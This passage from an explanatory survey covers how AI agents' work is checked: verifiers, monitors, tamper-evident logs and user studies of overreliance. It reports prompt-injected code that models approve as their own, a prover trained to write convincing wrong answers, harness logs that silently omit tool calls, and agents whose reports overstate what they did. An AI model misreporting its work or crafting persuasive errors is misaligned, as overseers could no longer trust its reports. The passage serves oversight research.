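If the firm opens a new conversation with the agent's model and asks it to check the work, the verifier has a separate context but uses the same model. The separate context removes one source of error. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own bug fixes more accurately in a new conversation. They also tested code written under the influence of malicious instructions planted in the files. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve such code when the conversation presented it as the model's own work.

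The new conversation should leave out the agent's verdict as well as its reasoning. *Anchoring bias* is the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that earlier scores compromise a model judge's independence.

It is less clear how much a different model adds. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Reviews by Opus 4.6 in a new conversation and by GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they found partly different errors. Together, one review from each model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models.

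Song's results also support new conversations less strongly than those of Khullar and colleagues, since the original model did not do significantly better in a new conversation than in the one where it wrote the work. But repeating the review in the same conversation is no substitute for a new one. In Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026), 26.2% of reported errors were real with a single review, compared with 21.0% when the model reviewed the work a second time. These figures call for caution because Song later excluded one set of reviews whose origin was uncertain and could not fully verify the other records from the original model.

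The same model in a new conversation is a partly independent verifier. It is worth using when the agent may have overlooked something, but it is less likely to catch errors that come from the model misunderstanding the subject.

### A verifier that reads only the agent's log

A verifier may use a different model and run outside the agent's control but still rely on the agent for its evidence. How much this matters depends on who writes the log and what the verifier has to check.

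A verifier can use a log to establish which calls ran if the software around the agent keeps the log and the agent cannot edit it. If the agent writes the log itself, the verifier is only checking the agent's own account of what it did.

Even an accurate log may not show whether an action took effect. Zhang and colleagues replayed 45 recorded attempts to configure a network, of which 32 had succeeded. A checker that saw only the commands and their immediate results could not tell which had succeeded, because those records did not show what had happened across the network. It rightly accepted none of them. EvidenceNet queried the routers afterwards and judged all 45 correctly. With only the agent's log, the law firm's verifier would likewise have to answer "unknown" when asked whether the three emails arrived.

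### A verifier that uses the agent's login

A verifier may read the system of record directly but log in with the agent's username and password. It then has fresh evidence, but it sees only what the agent can see. Suppose an agent at a law firm enters a deadline in its own calendar instead of the firm's shared one. A verifier with the same login may open the same calendar, find the entry and pass the work, although no lawyer can see the entry.

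A verifier that shares the agent's login can also change any records the agent can, so it might alter the evidence it is supposed to examine. The system's history will show both under one name, so people can't easily tell which of them made a change.

Giving the verifier a separate account that can read records but not change them solves most of this. The account still needs access to the right places, and the law firm should test that before relying on it. For example, the firm could email an address it knows is dead and see whether the verifier reports the bounce. IEEE similarly requires checking teams that share tools with developers to test first that the tools do not hide errors.

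## Evidence that a person can recheck

A verifier that the agent cannot influence may still give the lawyer no way to examine its verdict. An *inspectable verifier* shows its claims, evidence and gaps, so that a person can repeat the check or dispute the result. It has to pass four tests:

- It states the claim it tested. "Service incomplete" leaves the lawyer guessing, whereas she can look up "the email to the third lawyer bounced".
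- It names the source of its evidence, including who or what wrote each record.
- Someone else can repeat the check.
- It lists what it did not check, such as whether the other two lawyers opened their emails.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets similar requirements, adapted from the conditions accountants apply before agreeing to check a company's statement. A claim about an agent must specify the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "A person approves every external email" does not qualify, because it names no policy, period or records.

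An independent verifier that returns only a score fails most of these tests, and its scores may also be hard to tell apart. In LLM-as-a-Verifier, a language model reads the record of an agent's run and scores it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this system to score 180 runs on 36 tasks, and 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. On 14 of the tasks, the scores of the two best runs differed by less than 0.02.

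### A readable record can be false

A record that anyone can read can also be incomplete, because the harness usually writes it and may leave things out. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found such omissions in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. When a model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool calls were missing from its records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Everything left in such a record is accurate, so a reader has no reason to suspect a gap. These omissions were much rarer in other harnesses. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

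Dai and colleagues also removed, changed or added one entry in each of 115 records. They refined the changes until a strong model comparing both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. Three people then read each record, and by majority they flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals as altered. Claude Sonnet 5 did somewhat better, flagging 49% and 5%.

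Comparing the record with a second one worked far better than reading it closely. The researchers kept a separate ledger, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. On a new set of runs, a program that compared the two found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. So the law firm also needs records from another source, such as its mail server, even though the agent cannot edit the trace.

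### Turning a run into claims and checks

Agent-as-a-Verifier, the system that Sun, Chen and colleagues built, produces a certificate instead of a score. It uses language models in six separate roles, and works as follows:

1. **It extracts the claims.** A model turns the run's record and final answer into a graph of claims that shows which ones depend on which. A claim about a tool call points to the recorded call, not to the agent's summary of it.
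2. **It sets the obligations.** Another model lists the conditions that the finished work must meet. It sees the task and a description of the starting state but nothing of the run, so the agent cannot narrow the goal to what it happened to achieve. Each obligation also specifies whether the tool record is enough to settle it or whether someone has to examine the finished work.
3. **It challenges the obligations.** A critic looks for a result that would meet every condition and still fail the task, or one that would succeed but break a condition.
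4. **It runs the checks.** One model proposes a test for each obligation, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the result is good enough evidence.
5. **It combines the results.** Ordinary code, not a model, decides the verdict.

The possible verdicts are "verified", "supported", "partial", "unverified" and "refuted". "Supported" means every check passed but some of the evidence was limited. "Partial" means every check that ran passed, but at least one necessary check could not be run. If the only evidence for the final result is the record of tool calls, the verdict is "unverified". The certificate contains the claims, the checks, their output and whatever remains unresolved.

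Sun, Chen and colleagues tested the system on 445 recorded runs, five for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which agents carry out by typing commands. They rebuilt the final state of each run by replaying its commands, and used the certificates to choose the best of the five attempts. Only 36 tasks had both passing and failing runs, so the choice mattered only on those. Ranking by certificate put a passing run first on 30 of the 36, compared with 24 for LLM-as-a-Verifier using the same model. LLM-as-a-Verifier's best published setup, which used a different model, reached about 28, so the certificates' advantage over it is small. A tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied runs had passed, which may favor a method with only a few possible verdicts.

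The law firm would be judging one finished job rather than choosing among five, so individual certificates are more informative for it than the ranking. In one case, an agent wrote a fast program for a calculation with matrices (grids of numbers), and the program passed the benchmark's own tests. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the program's answer did not satisfy the equation given in the task. The certificate includes that input, so anyone can run the program on it and see the failure.

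In another case the certificate was wrong. The agent had to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query, and it chose the wrong one. The verifier marked the answer as verified because it matched the ranking that the agent itself had calculated. The law firm's deadline could be wrong for the same reason if the verifier took the starting date from the agent's notes. An inspectable certificate doesn't prevent this mistake, but a reader can see that the evidence came from the agent.

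With a stronger model in all six roles, the verdict on the document task changed to "partial". Other errors remained. Both models verified a repaired database by checking it against the agent's own repair. Both also rejected a correct program because it used a standard part of the Python language that wasn't on the task's list of permitted components.

The checks are slow. An agent produced a run in about three minutes at a cost of about two cents, but certifying it took tens of minutes. The system can also report problems to an agent that is still working. With this help, an agent completed 73 of 87 terminal tasks instead of 63, but the work took about ten times as long across the three benchmarks tested. Some of the gain may come from the extra work.

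### Choosing which decisions to show a person

A long agent run can contain more steps than anyone will read, and most of them need no attention. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues try to find the few decisions a user should verify and link each one to its evidence. Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, organizes the material before a language model, called the monitor, makes the judgment.

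The software first splits the record of a run into small pieces, each with an identifier and its original location. It then groups the pieces into behaviors, which consist of what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. It groups behaviors by task and links related groups to form a graph. Ordinary code does all of this without a model, so the same record always gives the same graph. The monitor reads the graph, lists the decisions worth raising with the user, and cites the pieces that support each one. The user can follow each citation back to the original text.

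To evaluate monitors, the researchers built AgentMonBench, which has three sets of 100 software examples:

- In *SpecGAP*, they deleted requirements from a task document. The monitor has to find the choices in the code that the document no longer settles.
- In *SilentSwap*, they made five changes to each program that contradict its documentation but still pass its existing tests.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision behind the objection.

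The last set is closest to the law firm's situation. All eight models tested cited at least one correct piece of evidence more often with the graph (37% to 61% of sessions) than with the original record (34% to 55%). Even with the graph, the best models cited no correct evidence in 39% of sessions. The set also covers only problems that users noticed, so it may leave out the mistakes that people most need help finding.

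A monitor that flags everything would find every important decision but be useless. The researchers therefore gave three of the models 50 sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without one.

| Monitor | Important sessions flagged, original record | False alarms, original record | Important sessions flagged, graph | False alarms, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
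| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

The graph improved both measures, but the usefulness of the alerts also depends on how many sessions contain a decision worth raising. If 100 of 1,000 sessions did, then at the rates in the table, GLM-5.3 with the graph would flag 54 of them, along with 144 of the other 900. Only about 27% of its alerts would be worth the user's time, and it would miss the other 46 sessions that contain such a decision.

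The researchers also connected the graph to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the checks of a connection to an outside service passed, but the records contained only a stored response. With the added review, Codex found this and told the user that the live connection was still untested. Without the review, Codex did not disclose the main problem in any of the five tasks. These examples illustrate the method but do not measure how often it works, and the researchers did not test whether it helps users make better decisions.

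For the law firm, a good monitor would pick out the agent's choice of October 2 as the starting date. The lawyer could then judge that choice without reading about the login, the upload and the three emails.

### Recording permission during the run

Some evidence is hard to reconstruct afterwards, especially evidence of who permitted an action. *Proof of Execution* describes a design that collects this evidence while the agent works. The process starts with a contract that states which person the agent acts for, which tools it may use and how long the permission lasts. This differs from a verification contract, which describes the expected result.

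The agent can propose actions, but only a separate component, the effector, has the credentials to make changes in the outside system. A gateway compares each proposal with the contract and signs a decision to allow or deny it. Before the effector makes a change, it must send an entry to a recorder and receive a signed acknowledgment.

After the run, a program called the validator checks the entries. The run must have begun with a valid permission, every action must fall within what the gateway allowed, and no change may follow a denial. The entries must also form an unbroken sequence and match the saved inputs. If every check passes, the system issues a certificate. A reviewer can replay the run from the saved inputs, so replaying the law firm's job would use the court's original responses and would not file the brief again.

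AlphaBitCore, the company behind the design, tested a prototype on a single computer, where it added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. In 10,000 trials of each kind, the validator rejected every run in which the researchers had bypassed the gateway or altered the entries, and accepted every unmodified run. These attacks broke the rules that the validator checks, so the result shows that the program works as intended, but not that it could withstand an attacker with a stolen signing key.

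The guarantee also depends on the effector being the only route to the outside system. If someone at the law firm gives the agent the calendar password, the agent can make changes that never reach the recorder. Because the recorder seals each entry before the change takes place, the entry alone doesn't show that the change succeeded. An entry for the third email would look normal even though the message later bounced.

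A certificate doesn't show whether the permitted action was a good one. If the contract allows the agent to add deadlines to the calendar, an entry for October 23 passes the check whether or not that date is correct.

### What a tamper-evident log proves

*Proof of Execution* and many similar designs rely on a *tamper-evident log*, in which later changes leave a visible trace. The usual method is a hash chain. A *hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the one before it:

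*h_i = H(h_{i−1}, i, e_i)*

Here *e_i* is the content of entry *i*, *h_i* is its fingerprint and *H* is the function that calculates the fingerprint. If someone edits entry 5, its fingerprint no longer matches. Recalculating that fingerprint breaks the link to entry 6, and so on to the end of the log. A person with full control of the log could still recalculate the whole chain, so someone outside has to keep a copy of an earlier fingerprint for comparison.

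Such a log proves only that an entry has not changed since the outsider received the fingerprint, though people often take it as proof that the step occurred. The entry may have been false when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues made a harness write 28 false records, half with a missing reply and half with an invented sentence, and the hash chain verified all 28. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) limits its claim for such fingerprints to the existence and integrity of a record, and excludes authorization, truthfulness and correctness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging design, does not try to guarantee that every event reaches the log.

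Yue Zhao and colleagues prove that better seals cannot solve the problem of missing entries. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March, and the agent's log contains two approved emails. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log would be identical either way, so anyone who reads only the log and declares the claim supported could be wrong.

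To confirm that every email was approved, the firm needs a separate record of all the emails sent, such as the log of a mail gateway that every email must pass through. Disproving the claim is easier, because one email missing from the list of approvals is enough, provided that the list is complete.

A fictional case in the same work shows why the last condition matters. The gateway recorded an email for which nobody can find an approval, but the approval log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its data. The researchers call this case "undecidable" because the approval may have existed. Another email was confirmed in the agent's chat window, but a complete log contains no approval for it, so it violates the firm's policy.

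| What someone wants to know | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed this entry? | A hash chain, if an outsider holds an earlier fingerprint |
| Did the step occur? | A matching record that the agent and its harness did not write |
| Are any steps missing? | A complete list from a system that every such action must pass through |
| Did a person approve it? | An earlier approval that covers this recipient and this file |
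| Was it the right step? | Someone's judgment of what the task required |

### The law firm's verification record

The law firm can now draw up a full record of its agent's work. Suppose the verifier uses its own read-only account to read each source at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, October 7, the morning after the filing. Each piece of evidence below would link to the original.

| Claim | Evidence and source | Result | Who can settle it |
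|---|---|---|---|
| The brief is on the docket | The entry dated October 6 on the court's docket | Pass | Machine |
| The filed document is the one the lawyer approved | Matching hashes of the file on the docket and the approved file | Pass | Machine |
| The approved file was the right version | The file itself | Open | Lawyer |
| The email reached the first lawyer's mail server | Delivery log and attachment hash from the firm's mail server | Pass | Machine |
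| The email reached the second lawyer's mail server | Delivery log and attachment hash from the firm's mail server | Pass | Machine |
| The email reached the third lawyer's mail server | Bounce message received at 4:09 p.m. on October 6 | Fail | Machine |
| The agent sent no other emails | The mail gateway's list of three messages from the agent's account | Pass | Machine |
| The 21-day rule applies | The text of Rule 31 and any orders in the case | Open | Lawyer |
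| For the first two parties, the period runs from October 6 | Delivery log; the agent used October 2, from the brief | Open | Lawyer |
| Twenty-one days after October 6 is October 27 | Calculation | Pass | Machine |
| The calendar shows October 27 | The firm's shared calendar, which shows October 23 | Fail | Machine, once the lawyer confirms the starting date |
| The third party's deadline | No successful delivery yet | Unknown | Lawyer |

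Below the table, the verifier lists what it did not check:

- whether the first two lawyers opened the email, or whether it went to a spam folder
- the third lawyer's current address
- whether the brief's arguments and citations are correct
- any bounce that arrived after 9 a.m.

A machine can verify a line if someone has already fixed the expected answer and the verifier can read the relevant system. For the lines left to the lawyer, it can still help by showing October 2 and October 6 side by side, with the source of each date.

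Some machine checks, such as comparing hashes, need care too. If the court stamps a filing number on each page of a brief, the hashes will differ even though its text is the same. The verifier then has to compare the text or report that it could not confirm the match.

In the table, a "pass" for delivery means only that the mail server accepted the email. The lawyer may not have seen it.

The firm could show the expected and actual values side by side, so that "October 27" appears next to "October 23". *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface of this kind for agents that operate ordinary applications. The user specifies what should change and what must stay the same, and a separate verifier checks both on fresh screens. The interface also marks which actions the user can reverse, which she can only compensate for (as the firm could by resending the brief)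 and which are final. In a study with 37 participants, the interface increased trust and the sense of control over recovery compared with a chat interface, although the agent's results were the same in both. These findings do not show that participants found more errors.

### Training models to produce checkable work

The lawyer's lines in the record may require her to follow a chain of reasoning, and some researchers have tried to train models to make their reasoning easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study that used school mathematics problems, is the best-known early attempt. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, alternated between a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky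 role, in which it was rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The same method can therefore teach a model to write more convincing errors. The method also reduced accuracy, with the trained model solving about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. The researchers call this loss the "legibility tax".

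Kim and Lee (2026) avoid most of this loss in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. This system got 56.9% of the answers right, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0%), while a single model trained to do both got 22.3%. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

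Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and have the person ask for small pieces of evidence that she can check herself. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses the example of a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule breaks at least one of its *J* requirements, checking one at random has at least a 1/*J* chance of finding a violation. The person rejects the schedule as soon as a check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

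If a schedule conflicts with one of 20 requirements, ten independent random checks would find the conflict only about 40% of the time. More checks would find it more often, but each also gives the person another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. If she does each check correctly 98% of the time, she has about an 82% chance of completing ten without a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc derive limits on both kinds of error, but these limits depend on how reliably people carry out each check. Their simulations did not measure that reliability because they used a second model in place of the person.

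## How well people find errors when they are shown the evidence

The law firm's verification record puts October 23 next to October 27 and links each date to its source. This helps only if the lawyer reading it notices the discrepancy. Designers of inspectable verifiers usually assume she will, because a person who can see the evidence should be able to find the error.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed agent runs and found that in 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. In experiments, people often miss such errors too. Researchers call accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong *overreliance*.

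### Three tasks at once

Magentic-UI is a research system from Microsoft whose agent operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. It shows the user its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors with this kind of display. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

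In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, because people often do something else while an agent works. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in:

- one of nine attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart
- five of ten attempts to list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site
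- ten of twelve attempts to calculate what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

The participant with the wrong pizza order had added garlic puffs and fries to it. The participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the browser showed only two. The cart was the system of record, and it was available in the same interface as the log.

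In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

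These figures measure what the person and the agent achieved together, so a wrong result does not always mean the person missed the error. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and thought that was probably good enough.

### A flowchart, citations or a checklist

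Participants found the display long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter summaries of a finished run. In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, used these summaries to judge whether the agent's answers were right. They could click parts of a summary to see highlighted screenshots, or open the full trace at any time.

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. Participants judged 39% of the wrong answers correctly.
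- The *citation* summary explained the answer in a short text with links to the evidence. Participants judged 52% of the wrong answers correctly.
- The *specification* listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests. Participants judged 65% of the wrong answers correctly.

Even with the specification, participants misjudged about a third of the wrong answers. The ranking of the three designs is also uncertain. The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, and each design had its own tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. Participants also spent the most time with it, averaging 542 seconds per wrong answer, against 427 for the flowchart and 294 for the citations. They also opened the full trace more often, which may have helped them as much as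 the list did.

### Faster and more confident, with no more errors found

For the third study, the researchers combined the best parts of these designs in one interface. It showed the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace, and users could click on any requirement or assumption to see the relevant text and screenshot. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had, and a red X meant the evidence contradicted the requirement.

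Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the ordinary display and four with the new interface. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each run and could use the web freely.

| | Ordinary display | New interface | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to find an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
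| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers, not from finding more errors. The published percentages and average ratings imply that participants detected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two right answers with the ordinary display and none with the new interface. Participants who missed an error became more confident that the wrong answer was right.

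An *effect size* expresses a difference relative to how much individual results vary, which makes it possible to compare seconds with ratings. The measure in the table, Hedges' *g*, is

*g = J × (M_new − M_old) / s*

Here *M_new* and *M_old* are the two averages, *s* is the standard deviation (how far results typically lie from their average), and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. Participants found errors 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the time difference by the standard deviation gives 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

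The confidence interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study does not show whether the interface helps people judge answers. The interval for time also includes zero. The interval for participants' confidence barely excludes zero, and it was calculated as if 22 different people had made the 22 judgments, when at most 12 people made them.

A study in which 12 people each try two designs has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size is about 0.9 or more. It would usually miss smaller improvements that might still be worthwhile. A study of this size can show that people make a certain kind of mistake and how they explain it, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common the mistake is or for ranking similar designs.

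### Rebuilding the pages the agent used

People miss errors partly because much of the material in a trace is irrelevant. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 recorded runs of web agents and marked the steps a person would need to see to verify the answer. Runs averaged 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 (25%) were evidence. The others included homepage loads, abandoned searches and failed clicks.

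Their system, HANSEL, is designed to show only the evidence. It converts the log into a standard list of steps, each recording what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the web address. It then groups consecutive steps at the same address into pages. A language model receives these pages with the user's request and the agent's answer, and selects the pages and passages that the answer depends on.

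HANSEL opens the live page inside its own window, repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and filter choices, and highlights the relevant passages in red. A link alone often opens the page without the agent's search terms and filters. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searches Highland Park. The user can see the wrong location on the rebuilt page and correct it there without losing the student filter or the price sorting.

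This works well for searches, but a live page shows the website as it is now, which may differ from what the agent saw. It would also be a bad way to review the law firm's emails, since repeating the agent's clicks could send them again.

In a test on the 96 runs, 80% of the pages HANSEL selected were evidence pages, and it found 86% of all the evidence pages. A user who looks only at its selection would therefore miss about one evidence page in seven. The model also sometimes treated its own reasoning as text on the page.

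Fourteen people used HANSEL and an ordinary chat interface to check eight answers, half of them wrong. The ordinary interface showed the answer, links to sources and the full list of steps. Participants had to submit the correct answer, so when the agent was wrong they had to find the error and fix it.

| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when participants submitted a correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
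| Correct submissions, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct submissions, when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The times in the table cover only the 88 of the 112 tasks that participants completed correctly. This could be misleading if HANSEL also led people to submit wrong answers quickly, but the estimated saving was almost the same for all 112 tasks (45 seconds, compared with 43 for the correct ones).

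The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, participants made 19 correct submissions out of 28 instead of 17. Confidence rose much more clearly, as it did in the third Magentic-UI study. Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants used the evidence pages to start their own investigation, while others only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps. Participants knew that a researcher was watching and wanted correct answers, so people may check less carefully in ordinary use.

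### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In the second Magentic-UI study, half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the agent can still make a mistake in carrying it out, such as searching for apartments with the right filters in the wrong city. A short summary may show the plan but omit the detail that contains the error.

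Similarly, a flowchart of the law firm's job would show that the agent counted 21 days and entered the deadline, but not that it counted from the wrong date.

Leaving out the process also caused problems. Several participants had trouble interpreting the list of requirements because they could not see how the items fitted into the agent's work, so the third interface linked each item to the trace.

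The check marks in that interface may have caused a different problem. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check mark even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A user could easily mistake this for an independent check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a row of incorrect green check marks might have raised users' confidence, but they did not test this by removing the marks. The law firm therefore has good reason to reserve a "pass" for claims that the verifier has tested against an outside source.

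Participants also tended to check the easiest parts of the work. Many confirmed the agent's arithmetic or compared the text with the screenshots but missed an error elsewhere.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how people respond to a passing result by asking 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants had to run a set of checks on each program and get a pass before handing it in. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. In a third of the tasks, the agent's program had a *silent defect*, a mistake that the checks did not detect.

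One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the program was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far participants got in each case:

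| Stage | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's particular requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In the two other successful cases, participants found the defect in a different way, one of them by reading the code.

These numbers partly support the idea that people who see the evidence will find the error. Participants understood the revealing evidence in 30 of the 35 cases where it was on the screen. But they had usually chosen the test themselves and so had some idea of what to look for, which a person reading a prepared record may not. In the other five cases, they did not recognize the defect. Far more cases failed before such evidence appeared, because participants ran general checks or asked the agent to check its own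 work without saying what to look for.

The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall figure depends on which defects the researchers planted. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Finding what the agent left out

Evidence of what an agent did can't directly show what it failed to do. In the recipe task, the agent often did not scroll down to the section on appetizers. Screenshots of the recipes it found would have been accurate but would not have shown the ones it missed. A participant in the third Magentic-UI study worried that the agent's search might be incomplete and said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." The same problem occurs in legal research when an agent overlooks an important case.

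HANSEL can expose an extreme version of this problem. One agent answered a question about wheelchair-accessible bars from its general knowledge. HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show for that answer, so the user might wonder where it came from. But the display looks complete if an agent consults two good sources and misses a third.

To notice a partial gap, a person needs to compare the work with the original request. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present Trace2Flow, a tool they built that makes this easier in some cases. It turns the trace of a finished run into a graph in which each box is an operation, such as reading a file or writing to a spreadsheet, and the lines show how data passes between operations. The user can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, or run that step again.

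In one task, the agent had to save all the books on a list to one sheet, the fiction to a second and the nonfiction to a third. The prompt left out the third sheet, so the agent never wrote to it. The graph showed two branches leading to sheets instead of three, and one participant pointed to the missing branch as evidence that the work was incomplete.

Twenty people who regularly used agents reviewed finished runs with or without the graph. They judged the work correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with it (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%), a statistically significant difference. This is the strongest evidence among these studies that a display can help people find errors. However, every run contained an error, so "the task failed" was always the right answer. A tool that only made people more suspicious would also have improved their results, and the study could not measure how often the graph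 leads people to reject good work.

The graph also helped more with some errors than others. When the prompt had mixed up which articles should go to a chat channel and which to a spreadsheet, correct judgments rose from one to five out of six. When the agent had accepted a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as European, they rose only from two to three out of six, because the graph did not show where the place was.

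Differences between the studies may explain why the graph helped in the Trace2Flow study when the flowchart had done worst in the second Magentic-UI study. Two of the four errors in the Trace2Flow study changed the structure of the work, and the graph also let people inspect the data at each step. A flowchart of main actions is less useful when the agent takes the right steps but gets a detail wrong. Magentic-UI users also always had the full trace, while people without the graph in the Trace2Flow study had only a list of completed steps and the output.

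Accuracy also varied with how participants used the evidence. Those who looked only at the output judged correctly in one of ten sessions. One of them saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet and assumed that the work was right. Participants who compared different sources, such as the prompt and the output, were correct in 17 of 23 sessions. Participants chose how to check, so the more careful ones may have been better at the task anyway. Still, the pattern fits the argument in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) that a human check is limited by what the person can observe. Someone who sees only the finished product may notice that something is wrong without being able to tell where the mistake began.

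### How developers check in practice

People in experiments know that they are supposed to look for errors. To learn what people do at work, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers, most of whom used agents every day. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put effort into planning the task with it beforehand and reviewed the result afterwards, often with one of four shortcuts:

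- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One developer, who looked at the plan and the result, said of the steps between them, "I don't care what it does in between."
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several added that this depends on having good tests.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's explanations or a summary of the changes for anything that looked wrong.
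- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

The first two shortcuts match the mistakes in the experiments, where participants accepted answers because the process was reasonable or the checks had passed. The last shortcut is worrying because people may check least carefully where they are least able to recognize an error. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but separate agents can make the same mistake, as the experiments with independently written programs showed.

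The developers had practical reasons for working this way. Agents produce a lot of code, and people find it harder to review code they did not write. Each time an agent fixes something, it may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness.

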